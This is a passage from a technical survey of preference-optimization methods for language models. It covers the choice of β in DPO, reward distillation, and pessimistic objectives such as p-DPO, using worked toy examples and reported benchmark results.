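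| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO leads on three of the four measures, but its margin over DPO is about three points on the dialogues and negligible on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat questions. The GPT-4 column is based on 256 prompts, and according to the appendix, the judge was the smaller gpt-4o-mini.

The theory explains only part of why the weights help. DPO usually lowers the probability of the answers in its data, so the weights shrink during training, as Nguyen and colleagues observed. Pairs with tiny weights contribute almost nothing, which amounts to early stopping without a validation set. In the drifted example, where A and B have both become ten times less likely, the pair's weight is 0.01, so further training on it has almost no effect. This doesn't bring the policy back from C, because the pair's gap is still zero and no reweighting of comparisons between A and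 B can supply information about C.

The identity also assumes that the reference policy wrote the answers. Wu and colleagues mention that the TL;DR pairs came from a different, though similarly trained, model, so the weights are only approximately right even on the main test.

### Adjusting beta to the data

Wu and colleagues studied β by varying the training data. They started with the Anthropic helpfulness-harmlessness dialogues, in which the two answers are often close in quality. They then built a second dataset by replacing each rejected answer with a usually much worse one from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained Pythia models on each dataset and on an equal mixture of the two, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with the preferred answers in the data.

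For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate on close pairs from 42% to 33%, but a higher β helped on easy pairs. Wu and colleagues reason that close pairs are informative enough to justify large updates, while easy pairs carry little information and a low β lets the model overfit to them. The arithmetic of the loss supports this. At β = 0.5, the gradient on a pair has nearly vanished once the gap reaches 9, which may be too early to learn a subtle difference. The answers in an easy pair differ in crude ways that the policy can exploit quickly, and at β = 0.1 the loss keeps pushing the gap wider until it reaches about 46. But a Pythia model also wrote every rejected answer in the easy pairs, so a Pythia policy can lower its loss on them just by writing less like itself.

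Their method, β-DPO, sets a new β for each training batch. Let M be a pair's margin computed at a base value β_0, usually 0.1, and let M_0 be a running average of M over recent batches. Then

β_batch = [1 + α · (average M in the batch − M_0)] · β_0

The constant α sets how strongly β responds to a batch's average margin, and values of 0.6 to 1.0 worked best. With α = 0.6, a batch whose average margin is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13, and one that is 0.5 below gets 0.07. The margin comes from the policy being trained, so the method needs no reward model. For the same reason, "easy" pairs are those the policy already separates well, regardless of how much the responses actually differ in quality.

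Setting β separately for each pair did worse than setting it for each batch, which Wu and colleagues attribute to outliers. One possible reason is that, with α = 0.6, the formula would give a negative β to a pair whose margin is 2 below the average, so training would push the policy toward the rejected answer. Averaging over a batch makes negative values unlikely.

β-DPO also filters each batch. It assigns every pair a probability from a bell curve centred on M_0, with a running estimate of the standard deviation, and draws 80% of the batch accordingly. The pairs most likely to drop out have either a very high margin, and so little left to teach, or a very negative one, which may mean a wrong label. In a separate comparison of filters, removing the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients, which are those with the lowest margins, worked best. Low β may suit close pairs in general, but the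 pairs that the policy ranks most firmly the wrong way seem better left out.

| Method | Win rate, 410M (%) | Win rate, 1.4B (%) | Win rate, 2.8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Changing β only | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| β-DPO (changing β and filtering) | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

At the two smaller sizes, changing β alone added only about one point, so most of the gain there came from combining it with the filter. Changing β also did not prevent win rates from falling as more easy pairs were mixed into the data. With 10% easy pairs, DPO won 50.2% of comparisons and batch-level β won 57.7%. With 40%, they won 29.2% and 34.9%, and setting β for each pair won only 16.8%.

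The method also raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval2 win rate of larger models, from 40.4% to 43.4% for Llama3-8B and from 21.0% to 23.6% for Mistral-7B. Mistral's raw win rate fell slightly, from 21.6% to 20.4%. Wu and colleagues didn't measure KL divergence from the reference model, so we can't tell from their results whether a changing β gives better answers at the same divergence or just a better amount of divergence.

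### Beta in published recipes

Published values of β range from 0.01 to 5, but much of that spread comes from the use of two versions of the loss. Standard DPO sums the log-ratios over an answer's tokens. Many open-model recipes use a length-normalized version, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. For two answers of equal length, this is the same as dividing β by that length. A normalized β of 5 therefore acts like a standard β of 0.1 for 50-token answers and 0.01 for 500-token ones.

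The use of β = 5 seems to spread partly by convention. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, used the normalized loss with β = 5 for seven open models, including OLMo-2-7B, Apertus-8B and SmolLM-3-3B, and β = 0.5 for OLMo-2-1B. It kept these settings fixed across datasets so that only the data varied. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used the same loss and β = 5 for OLMo-2-7B on that model's official preference mixture. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) searched over learning rates and batch sizes but kept β at 5. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) did vary β, but near the defaults from earlier recipes, such as the one for Tülu 3, a 2024 open model.

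Standard DPO runs use much smaller values of β. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses 0.1, and Im and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.3, depending on the model, but between 0.3 and 3 for their own length-normalized method. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) likewise raised β to 2 when testing a length-normalized variant, because normalizing weakens the effective regularization. The variant still did significantly worse on two chat benchmarks.

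*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open multimodal models, describes a wider search over the learning rate, β and the batch size for standard DPO, the length-normalized loss and an online version that trains on fresh answers. The search scored each setting by its average change in benchmark results from the SFT model. Hyperparameter lists usually give β and the learning rate but not the resulting KL, which makes it hard to place these models on a curve of quality against drift.

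Mahadik and colleagues give the best evidence on whether a published β also works for other datasets and model sizes. Their main Qwen3 runs used Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data for Olmo 3. The part of the grid shared by all five model sizes had β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. The best overall configuration had β = 0.01 at every size, but that was the lowest value in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower. When they repeated the shared grid on UltraFeedback, the configuration that had been best on Dolci was the worst of the nine for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The ranking of configurations by chat quality was similar at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and similar from 4 billion up, but differed between these two groups.

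One recommendation is to treat another model's settings as a starting point for a small search on the target model. Short runs keep the compute for this search manageable, since after about 30% of training the ranking of configurations already had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size.

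## Training the policy to match a reward model's scores

Raising β slows the growth of DPO's margins, but with one label per pair, the loss keeps falling no matter how wide a margin gets. Reward distillation replaces the label with the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers, and trains the policy until its margin equals that difference.

### The distillation loss

Fisch and colleagues call their version distilled DPO, or d-DPO. It has three steps:

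1. Train an explicit reward model on the comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as in RLHF.
2. Score both responses in every training pair.
3. Train the policy to minimize the average of (s(y_1) − s(y_2) − βu)², where s is the reward model's score and u is the log-ratio gap of y_1 over y_2.

The scoring happens once, before policy training starts, and can run in parallel. It is much faster than generating text, which reinforcement learning has to do throughout training. The training loop is then nearly the same as DPO's. The loss doesn't use the preference label, because swapping the two responses flips the sign of both the score gap and u, which leaves the squared loss unchanged.

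In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. At β = 0.5 the loss on that pair is (1 − 0.5u)², which is lowest at u = 2, the same gap as in the best policy for the true rewards. If training overshoots to u = 10, the loss is 16 and the next step narrows the gap. DPO's loss at u = 10 is 0.007 and keeps falling as u grows.

### Theorem 1 and the pairs it needs

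Fisch and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that any policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the KL-penalized objective of RLHF, for any β above zero. The reward can come from any source, so it need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem assumes that the reward is finite, the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, the policy can be any distribution, and every pair of responses to every prompt has a nonzero chance of appearing in the training data.

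The optimal policy π_opt has a margin equal to the reward difference on every pair, so its loss is zero. Any other minimizer also has zero loss on every pair, and so has the same log-ratio gaps as π_opt. Two policies with the same gaps can differ only by a constant factor, and that factor is 1 because probabilities add up to 1, so π_opt is the only minimizer.

The condition on the pairs is the hard one to meet. The earlier policy that gave A 0.0985, B 0.01 and C 0.8915 has a gap of 2 between A and B, so its distillation loss on that pair is zero, even though it is much worse than the reference. Distillation on A and B alone therefore constrains C no more than DPO does. If the reward model also scores C, and correctly gives it the same score as B, the loss on the pair of A and C is 5, because the gap there is about −2.5 when it should be 2.

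Any set of pairs that connects all the responses, directly or through other responses, determines the policy, so A with B and A with C are enough here. But every response has to appear in at least one pair, and a prompt may have 10^94 possible responses.

### IPO as distillation with a constant gap

IPO is a special case of reward distillation in which the reward model gives every preferred response a score of 1 and every rejected response a score of 0, treating every preference as equally strong. The score gap is then 1 on every pair, so the distillation loss becomes (m − 1)², which is IPO's loss. (Under the convention with a target of 1/2, the scores are 1/2 and 0.)

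This is literally true only if no response wins one comparison and loses another, since such a response would need two scores at once. Fisch and colleagues show how IPO's targets can conflict otherwise. If people prefer y1 to y2 and y2 to y3, IPO's target of 1 for each pair puts y1 two units above y3. Adding a comparison in which y1 beats y3 should strengthen the case for y1. But IPO's target for that pair is also 1, which conflicts with the other two, and the best compromise shrinks the distance between y1 and y3 to 4/3. An explicit reward model that scores the three responses at 2, 1 and 0 gives targets of 1, 1 and 2, and one policy can meet all of them.

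### What a reward model can add

The reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO would, so it is fair to ask what it can contribute.

Matching a reward model's scores gives the policy finite targets, though they can still be very large. Fisch and colleagues point out that the scores are real numbers, so the reward model never predicts a preference with complete certainty. But a reward model flexible enough to fit each pair separately would, like a DPO policy, lower its loss by widening every gap, and at β = 0.1 a score gap of 10 gives the policy a target log-ratio gap of 100. In practice, developers limit the gaps through how they train the reward model. They can regularize it, and they can stop when its accuracy on held-out pairs peaks, which is a sensible criterion for a model used only to rank answers. They then choose separately how long to train the policy, whereas DPO fits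 the preferences and trains the policy in a single run.

A reward model also pools evidence from similar pairs, so it can give two nearly equal answers nearly equal scores. In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found that the two answers have equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. Distillation should give such a pair a target near zero, whichever answer is labeled as preferred.

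The reward model can also be larger than the policy, since it isn't needed after training. Because the loss needs no labels, developers can sample new responses and score those as well, which may be the most important advantage. A policy trained only on the original pairs still relies on its own generalization for all other responses. It can learn from the reward model's scores on unfamiliar responses only if those responses are included in training.

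### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Whether that judgment is better than DPO's was a question that Rafailov and colleagues left open in the original paper. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested it on three instruction-tuned models. They trained each as an explicit reward model and, separately, with DPO, on one of three preference datasets: Chatbot Arena conversations, Anthropic's helpfulness-harmlessness dialogues or UltraFeedback. They then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred answer higher, on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. These are the accuracies averaged over the three training sets:

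| Model | Same dataset, implicit (%) | Same dataset, explicit (%) | Other datasets, implicit (%) | Other datasets, explicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward model and DPO's implicit one were about equally accurate on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, with an average lead of about 3 points. It was also more accurate when they changed only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the responses (to ones written by Llama 3).

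When Gemma-2B was trained on the Arena data, however, its implicit reward ranked UltraFeedback pairs about a point more accurately than the explicit model did, and scored 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench, a collection of harder tests. With the other two training datasets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

The 3-point lead is small compared with the drop in accuracy for both kinds of reward. The explicit Gemma-2B model fell from 74.5% to 64.0%, so it misranked more than a third of unfamiliar pairs.

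The explicit reward model's lead was still large enough to affect the policy. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and DPO trained on the answers with the highest and lowest rewards. The starting DPO model scored 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Iterative training raised this to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

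Distillation on the original pairs has helped less. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as judge, Fisch and colleagues' d-DPO beat the SFT model 65.6% of the time, and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. In a direct comparison between d-DPO and DPO, each won 48.2% of the time. d-DPO's gains were clearer on data with a deliberate length bias.

### Scoring more responses

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, arrived at nearly the same loss independently, and they did use new responses. Their method, value-based calibration, minimizes

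(βu − [s(y_1) − s(y_2)]/σ_x)²

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the scores across the responses sampled for prompt x. They drew 8 responses per dialogue prompt and 16 per summarization prompt from the SFT model and scored them all. They trained on every pair, with extra weight on the pairs that the policy fitted worst.

Dividing by σ_x keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training, but it also discards the size of the spread. In the A/B/C example, the standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.49, so at β = 0.5 the target for u is 4.1 instead of 2. If A's true advantage were 0.1 instead of 1, the target would still be 4.1, because σ_x would shrink by the same factor. The method therefore moves the policy as far on a prompt where all the answers are about equally good as it does elsewhere, possibly in response to noise in the scores.

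The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO trained on responses from the same pipeline, but received only their ranking. With GPT-4 as judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogues and 20.9 on summaries. Two PhD students who compared responses to 100 prompts also favored value-based calibration. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to their reward model, which was 67.8% accurate on dialogues and 73.3% on summaries. This explanation is plausible, but two datasets are too few to confirm it. The methods also used the same β of 0.05 and were not matched on KL, so part of the lead may come from the runs ending at different KL divergences.

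### Fresh responses in every round

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the same squared loss online. In each round, the current policy π_t writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the next policy minimizes

(β · [log(π(y_1)/π_t(y_1)) − log(π(y_2)/π_t(y_2))] − [s(y_1) − s(y_2)])²

The log-ratios now use the policy from the previous round as the reference, instead of the SFT model. The paper writes 1/η where this formula has β. The second response can come from the current policy or from a fixed dataset.

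Fresh responses deal with most of the coverage problem. If the policy drifted toward C, it would generate C often, the reward model would score it, and the next round would make C less likely. But because the reference moves, each round's finite target adds to the last. If every round fits perfectly, ten rounds at β = 0.5 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.05, with a gap of 20 between A and B. The number of rounds therefore affects how far the policy moves from the original reference, as β does in distillation.

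Gao, Chang and colleagues report that on summarization, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL beat models trained with DPO and with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, further trained with REBEL, scored 30.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval2. REBEL needs less memory than PPO, which has to hold four large models at once.

### Measuring the mismatch

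NVIDIA developed reward-aware preference optimization to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, a 340-billion-parameter model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, generalize it to

D[βu ‖ η · (s(y_1) − s(y_2))]

where η rescales the scores and D is any measure of the mismatch between the two numbers. With the squared difference, this is distillation. NVIDIA's original version first turns both numbers into preference probabilities with the logistic function, and D is the KL divergence between those probabilities. This amounts to DPO with a soft label. If the score gap implies that people prefer y_1 73% of the time, the loss trains the policy to predict 73% instead of 100%. DPO is the special case with an infinite score gap.

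Both losses are lowest at the same margin, but they differ a lot away from it. Suppose the target margin is 1 and the policy overshoots to 5. The paper's loss, half the squared difference, is 8, while the KL loss is 0.77. If the target is 8 and the policy has reached 4, the squared loss is again 8, but the KL loss is only 0.016, because both margins give a predicted preference above 98%. The squared loss therefore puts much of its weight on matching large margins exactly, though this hardly changes the predicted preferences.

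Sun and colleagues tested the variants with a gold reward model, which labelled and scored the training data and also judged the results. They started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the fixed pairs, they sampled several responses per prompt from the SFT model and paired the best one with a random one. The table shows win rates against the SFT model on held-out chat prompts:

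| Training | 8B (%) | 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed pairs, order only | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| KL version, fixed pairs, gold scores | 69.1 | 78.7 |
| Squared version, fixed pairs, gold scores | 63.3 | 72.1 |
| KL version, fresh responses, gold scores | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Squared version, fresh responses, gold scores | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| KL version, fresh responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.9 |
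| Squared version, fresh responses, learned reward model | 57.3 | 52.6 |

The top three rows show no advantage for simple distillation over DPO. Even with perfect scores, the squared loss did clearly worse than DPO, which used only the information about which answer was better. The KL version roughly matched DPO at 8 billion parameters and trailed it at 70 billion, where there was only one run per method. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference. However, the setting favours DPO, because the gold model labelled every pair correctly and the labels had no bias for the scores to correct.

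### Offsets and weights

Other methods keep DPO's loss and use the scores to adjust it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number from the margin:

−log σ(m − Δ), where Δ = α · f(score of y_w − score of y_l)

Here f is an increasing function and α sets the size of the offset. The scores can come from human ratings, a classifier or a reward model. If the offset Δ is 1, the loss has the same slope at a margin of 1 as DPO's loss has at a margin of 0. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows past the offset, so the offset is a minimum rather than a target. The offset helps the policy separate strong preferences from weak ones but does not limit drift.

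Amini and colleagues measured drift, which many papers on these methods don't do. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and plotted each run's average reward against its KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, the offset method produced all the runs that no other run beat on both reward and divergence. With 7,500 pairs, it produced 66% of them. In a similar test on toxicity, its share was 100% with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. The same classifier supplied the scores and defined success, so these tests show how well the method works when the scores contain no errors.

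*Margin Adaptive DPO* multiplies DPO's loss on each pair by a weight. With h for the reward model's score gap in favour of the preferred answer, the weight is

w = σ(c · h)/σ(h), or 1 if h is −τ or lower

The coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps, falls to 1 when the gap reaches a threshold τ, and is below 1 for larger gaps. Like β-DPO, this is meant to strengthen the signal from close pairs and weaken it from easy ones, but it adjusts each pair separately and uses a margin from a reward model.

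Suppose many people label the same pair. If h is 0.5 and c is 2, the weighted loss is lowest at the intended margin of 1 instead of 0.5. If h is 3, c is 0.5 and τ is at most 3, the intended margin is 1.5, but the loss is lowest at 2.85, because the few people who preferred the worse answer contribute pairs with h = −3, and the exception sets the weight of those pairs to 1. The method therefore barely weakens the signal from easy pairs. This fits the paper's ablation, in which strengthening close pairs produced most of the gain and weakening easy ones mattered only for greedy decoding (always picking the most likely token). On summarization with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method's net win rate was about 5% better than β-DPO's at ordinary sampling temperatures. With one label per pair, the weights limit the margin no more than β does.

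### A separate score for the policy network

Nath and colleagues' method, DRDO, also has "reward distillation" in its name but works differently. It adds a small output layer to the policy network that predicts a score for each response, ŝ, and minimizes

(s(y_1) − s(y_2) − [ŝ(y_1) − ŝ(y_2)])² − α(1 − p)^γ · log[π(y_w)/(1 − π(y_l))]

where p is σ(log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)) and γ and α are constants. The squared term trains the new output layer, so it affects what the model writes only through the parameters they share. The other term has to do most of the work on the policy. For an answer of any length, π(y_l) is almost zero, so the term is nearly a supervised loss on the preferred answer, with more weight on pairs where the policy doesn't yet favour it. There is no reference policy in the loss and so no implicit reward to match.

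When policies trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles, DRDO's summaries beat DPO's about 80% of the time, with GPT-4o as judge. The gap was smaller in an indirect comparison, where human-written summaries beat DRDO's 52.8% of the time and DPO's 58.5%. In an ablation on 40 prompts, the full method beat a version with only the squared term 90% to 10%, as one would expect if that term hardly trains the policy to write. It also beat a version with only the other term 85% to 15%, which is more surprising and deserves a larger test.

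### Copied errors and missing responses

Theorem 1 guarantees the best policy for the reward the developer supplies, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A at 1 and B at 0, but scores C at 2 when its true reward is 0. If the pairs cover all three responses and the policy fits them perfectly at β = 0.5, the policy gives C a probability of 0.83 and A a probability of 0.15. Its expected true reward is 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the reference policy.

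The last two rows of Sun and colleagues' results show this at scale. They trained a reward model on the preference data and optimized the policies against it with fresh responses. The policies barely improved on the SFT model and did far worse than DPO. The reward model's scores kept rising while the gold scores fell, as in RLHF. Lin and colleagues also used a learned reward model on fresh responses, and their policy improved. This may be because they used it only to choose the best and worst of eight samples, which leaves less room to exploit its errors than two or more rounds of direct optimization.

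When distillation uses fixed pairs, the policy can't learn the reward model's errors on responses outside those pairs, but the loss doesn't constrain the policy on those responses either. Sampling more responses extends the constraint but also exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors, especially if the responses are unlike the reward model's training data. Mao and colleagues name this as a limitation of their method.

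A larger β reduces the damage from a bad score, but it also reduces the improvement when the scores are correct. At β = 2, when C is overrated, the policy has an expected true reward of 0.37, close to the reference policy's 0.40. With correct scores, it reaches only 0.52, compared with 0.83 at β = 0.5.

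## Optimizing for the worst plausible reward model

Reward distillation passes a reward model's mistakes on to the policy, as in the example where the reward model overrated response C. To reduce this risk, Fisch and colleagues replace the single reward model with a set S of plausible ones and train the policy to do well even under the least favourable of them. This approach, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has to choose actions using only a fixed dataset, without trying them out.

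Their objective is

max over π of min over r in S of [E_π(r) − E_ref(r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

E_π(r) and E_ref(r) are the average rewards of the trained and reference policies' responses. The bracketed difference is the trained policy's net gain. Subtracting the reference policy's reward cancels any constant by which the reward models differ. It also gives the reference a net gain of zero under every model, so the highest achievable worst-case gain can't be negative. If S contains the true reward, the policy that solves the objective is therefore at least as good as the reference.

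Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this relative pessimism in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove a similar guarantee for control tasks, which holds whatever weight their method gives to consistency with the data. Absolute pessimism, which maximizes the worst-case reward without subtracting a baseline, improves on the baseline only if that weight is well chosen.

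Suppose S contains two reward models. Both score A at 1 and B at 0, but one correctly scores C at 0 and the other scores it at 2. At β = 0.5 the net gains are:

| Policy | A | B | C | Net gain if C is worth 0 | Net gain if C is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal for the correct model | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| Optimal for the wrong model | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.58 | 0.49 |
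| Best worst case | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The best worst-case policy leaves C at its reference probability, so C's score doesn't affect the policy's net gain. The policy moves probability only from B to A, where the two models agree. Its expected true reward is 0.64.

### Choosing the set

Fisch and colleagues warn that if the set S is too small, it may not contain any model close to the truth. With only the wrong model in S, the objective returns the third policy in the table. If S is too large, some model in it will penalize every departure from the reference. Adding a model that scores all responses equally is enough to cause this, because under that model any policy other than the reference incurs the KL penalty without earning more reward. They therefore recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

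However, the number of models matters less than what they disagree about. If S let the score of C, which is outside the data, lie anywhere from −100 to 100 but always kept A one point above B, the best worst-case policy would be the same as in the table. If S instead left it uncertain whether A scored above B, there would be no reason to change the policy at all.

### Theorem 2 and the order of moves

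The objective is hard to train on directly because it requires finding the worst reward model in S for every candidate policy. Theorem 2 replaces it with a simpler rule, which takes the optimal policy for each reward model in S and chooses the one closest to the reference policy in forward KL.

The proof first swaps the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward model comes first and the policy responds to it. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π_r has the closed form from DPO's derivation, and its net gain is β log Z − E_ref(r). The same derivation gives

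r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Averaging both sides over the reference policy's responses gives

E_ref(r) = β log Z − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)

so the net gain equals β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). The least favourable reward model is the one that allows the smallest net gain, and its optimal policy is the one closest to the reference. In the table, the net gains of 0.23 and 0.49 are β times the forward KL of the two fitted policies.

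A small example shows a problem with the swap. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference, S contains the opposite reward models (1, 0) and (0, 1), and β is 1. The policy fitted to either model gives the response that model prefers a probability of 0.73. The two policies are equally close to the reference, so according to the theorem both solve the objective. But each has a net gain of 0.12 under its own model and about −0.34 under the other. The reference has a net gain of zero under both models, and any other policy has a negative net gain under at least one of them. The reference therefore has the best worst case, although it is not the optimal policy for either model.

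The theorem fails here because the order of moves matters. A policy chosen after the reward model is known can always gain something, while one fixed beforehand may gain nothing. Fisch and colleagues justify swapping the order by noting that the objective is linear in the reward. The swap also requires the set of rewards to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, but they define S as a finite list.

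The theorem holds if S also includes all weighted averages of the reward models and the search covers the optimal policies for those averages. Adding the averages leaves the objective unchanged because, for any fixed policy, the worst average is never worse than the worst single model. In the two-response case, the equal average gives both responses a score of 0.5, and its optimal policy is the reference. In the table's example, the least favourable average puts about 38% of the weight on the wrong model, which gives C a score of 0.77 and leads to the policy in the last row.

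Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a similar result and state the missing condition, which a convex set of rewards such as a class of linear models satisfies. Their worst case ranges over all rewards in a class, with a penalty on each for fitting the preference data badly, rather than over a set fixed in advance. They also prove that the learned policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover well shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The bound's constant contains (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward, and this factor is about 22,000 at R = 5. With 92,000 comparisons, the bound is then larger than the whole range of rewards, so the result supports the approach in principle but doesn't usefully limit the shortfall in a real run.

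### A separate worst case for each response

The objective applies one reward model to all of the policy's responses. A simpler kind of pessimism lowers the reward of each response separately. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response an interval of possible rewards, r(y) ± κ(y). The worst case is then always the bottom of the interval, and the best policy is proportional to

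π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − κ(y))/β)

They set κ from the number of comparisons, so a rarely compared response gets a larger penalty. Their guarantee requires that comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt, so it does not cover a response like C, which appears in no comparisons.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common ways of combining reward models from one formula. The adjusted reward for a response is

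−β log(average of e^(−r/β) over the models)

The adjusted reward approaches the mean of the scores when β is large and the lowest score when β is small. If two models score C at 0 and 2, the adjusted reward at β = 0.5 is 0.34. When the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For C, this variance version gives −1, which is lower than either model's score. Hahami and colleagues note that this tends to happen when β is small, but still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles.

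Scoring each response pessimistically on its own can also lead to a different policy. If each response gets its lowest score, C gets 0, and the result is the second policy in the table. That policy avoids C, so its net gain is −0.20 if C is actually worth 2. Relative pessimism also accounts for the risk of moving away from C.

### The practical loss

Training on Theorem 2's rule directly would mean holding the policy exactly to one of the fitted solutions. Fisch and colleagues relax this requirement into a loss:

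(smallest distillation loss over the models in S) + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

In practice, they take the minimum separately for each small batch of examples. The forward KL averages over responses from the reference policy, so a developer can sample those responses once before training, and the penalty amounts to a supervised loss on them.

The penalty makes the loss pessimistic, even though the minimum looks optimistic because the policy only has to match the reward model that fits it best. Without the penalty, the policy that puts 0.83 on C would be a perfect solution, since it matches the wrong model exactly. With it, the loss selects the policy fitted to the correct model, which has a forward KL of 0.47 nats, over the one fitted to the wrong model, which has 0.98. By the argument behind Theorem 2, the closer policy belongs to the reward model that allows the smaller gain. But the choice depends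 only on distance, so the loss would have chosen the wrong model if that model had assigned less extreme rewards than the correct one.

The loss has the same gap as the theorem, because it compares the policy with each listed model but not with their averages. For the two opposite models, a small γ would leave the policy close to one of the fitted solutions, with a negative net gain under the other model. Taking the minimum batch by batch may reduce this problem in a real network, since different models can give the minimum on different batches, which pulls the shared parameters toward a compromise.

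### Pessimism with a single reward model

The loss is still pessimistic when S contains only one reward model. Proposition 4 shows that minimizing the penalized loss is equivalent to applying Theorem 2's rule to a larger set, made up of all rewards whose score differences are within an average squared difference of λ from the original model's. The developer's choice of γ determines λ, the distillation error that remains after training.

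Suppose that A and B are the only responses, the reference makes them equally likely, and the reward model scores A one point above B. At β = 0.5, distillation alone trains the policy to a log-ratio gap of 2, which gives A a probability of 0.88. With γ = 1, the gap is about 1.4 and A's probability is 0.80. This policy is optimal for a score difference of 0.7, the worst case in the proposition's range of 0.7 to 1.3.

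The single-model version is better justified than the one with several models. The swap in Theorem 2 is valid for a single model because the rewards close to it form a convex set, but the set of rewards close to at least one of several models is generally not convex.

### Pessimistic DPO

The same penalty works without a reward model. Pessimistic DPO, or p-DPO, minimizes

DPO loss + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

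Here the set of plausible rewards contains every implicit reward whose DPO loss is within λ of the minimum. DPO's loss barely changes once the margins are large, so the set contains both moderate and extreme rewards, and the penalty favours the moderate ones. This set is also convex, because DPO's loss is a convex function of the rewards.

The penalty also determines C's probability when the only comparison is A over B. For any given ratio of A to B, the forward KL is lowest when C keeps its reference probability. The policy that gave A 0.0985, B 0.01 and C the rest has a forward KL of 1.25 nats, while the policy with the same ratio and C at its reference probability of 0.30 has 0.28. The normalized penalty of N-DPO aims for the same outcome by assuming that a pair's total probability should stay constant, whereas in p-DPO this outcome follows from the KL.

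Liu and colleagues arrive at nearly the same loss, DPO plus a supervised loss on responses from a baseline policy. It matches p-DPO if the baseline is the reference policy, but their experiments used the preferred responses in the data as the baseline. With a single comparison, that version puts all the probability on A, which happens to be the best response, but the margin still goes to infinity.

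*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues that KL penalties can be too pessimistic because they exclude good policies that lie far from the reference. In its experiments, a policy trained without a KL penalty on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic reached high quality at a large KL divergence. The experiments used reinforcement learning, but a forward-KL penalty could exclude such policies for the same reason. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) also extended pessimistic objectives to reinforcement learning, with two algorithms, P3O and PRPO.

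### A finite target for the margin

To find where p-DPO stops, Fisch and colleagues approximate the forward KL using only the two responses in each pair. They write γ as β/α and hold the preferred response's probability fixed. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the loss on the pair is then, up to a constant,

log(1 + e^(−m)) + m/α

DPO's loss pushes the margin up with a force of σ(−m), and the penalty pulls it down with a force of 1/α. The two balance when σ(−m) = 1/α, which gives

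u = log(α − 1)/β

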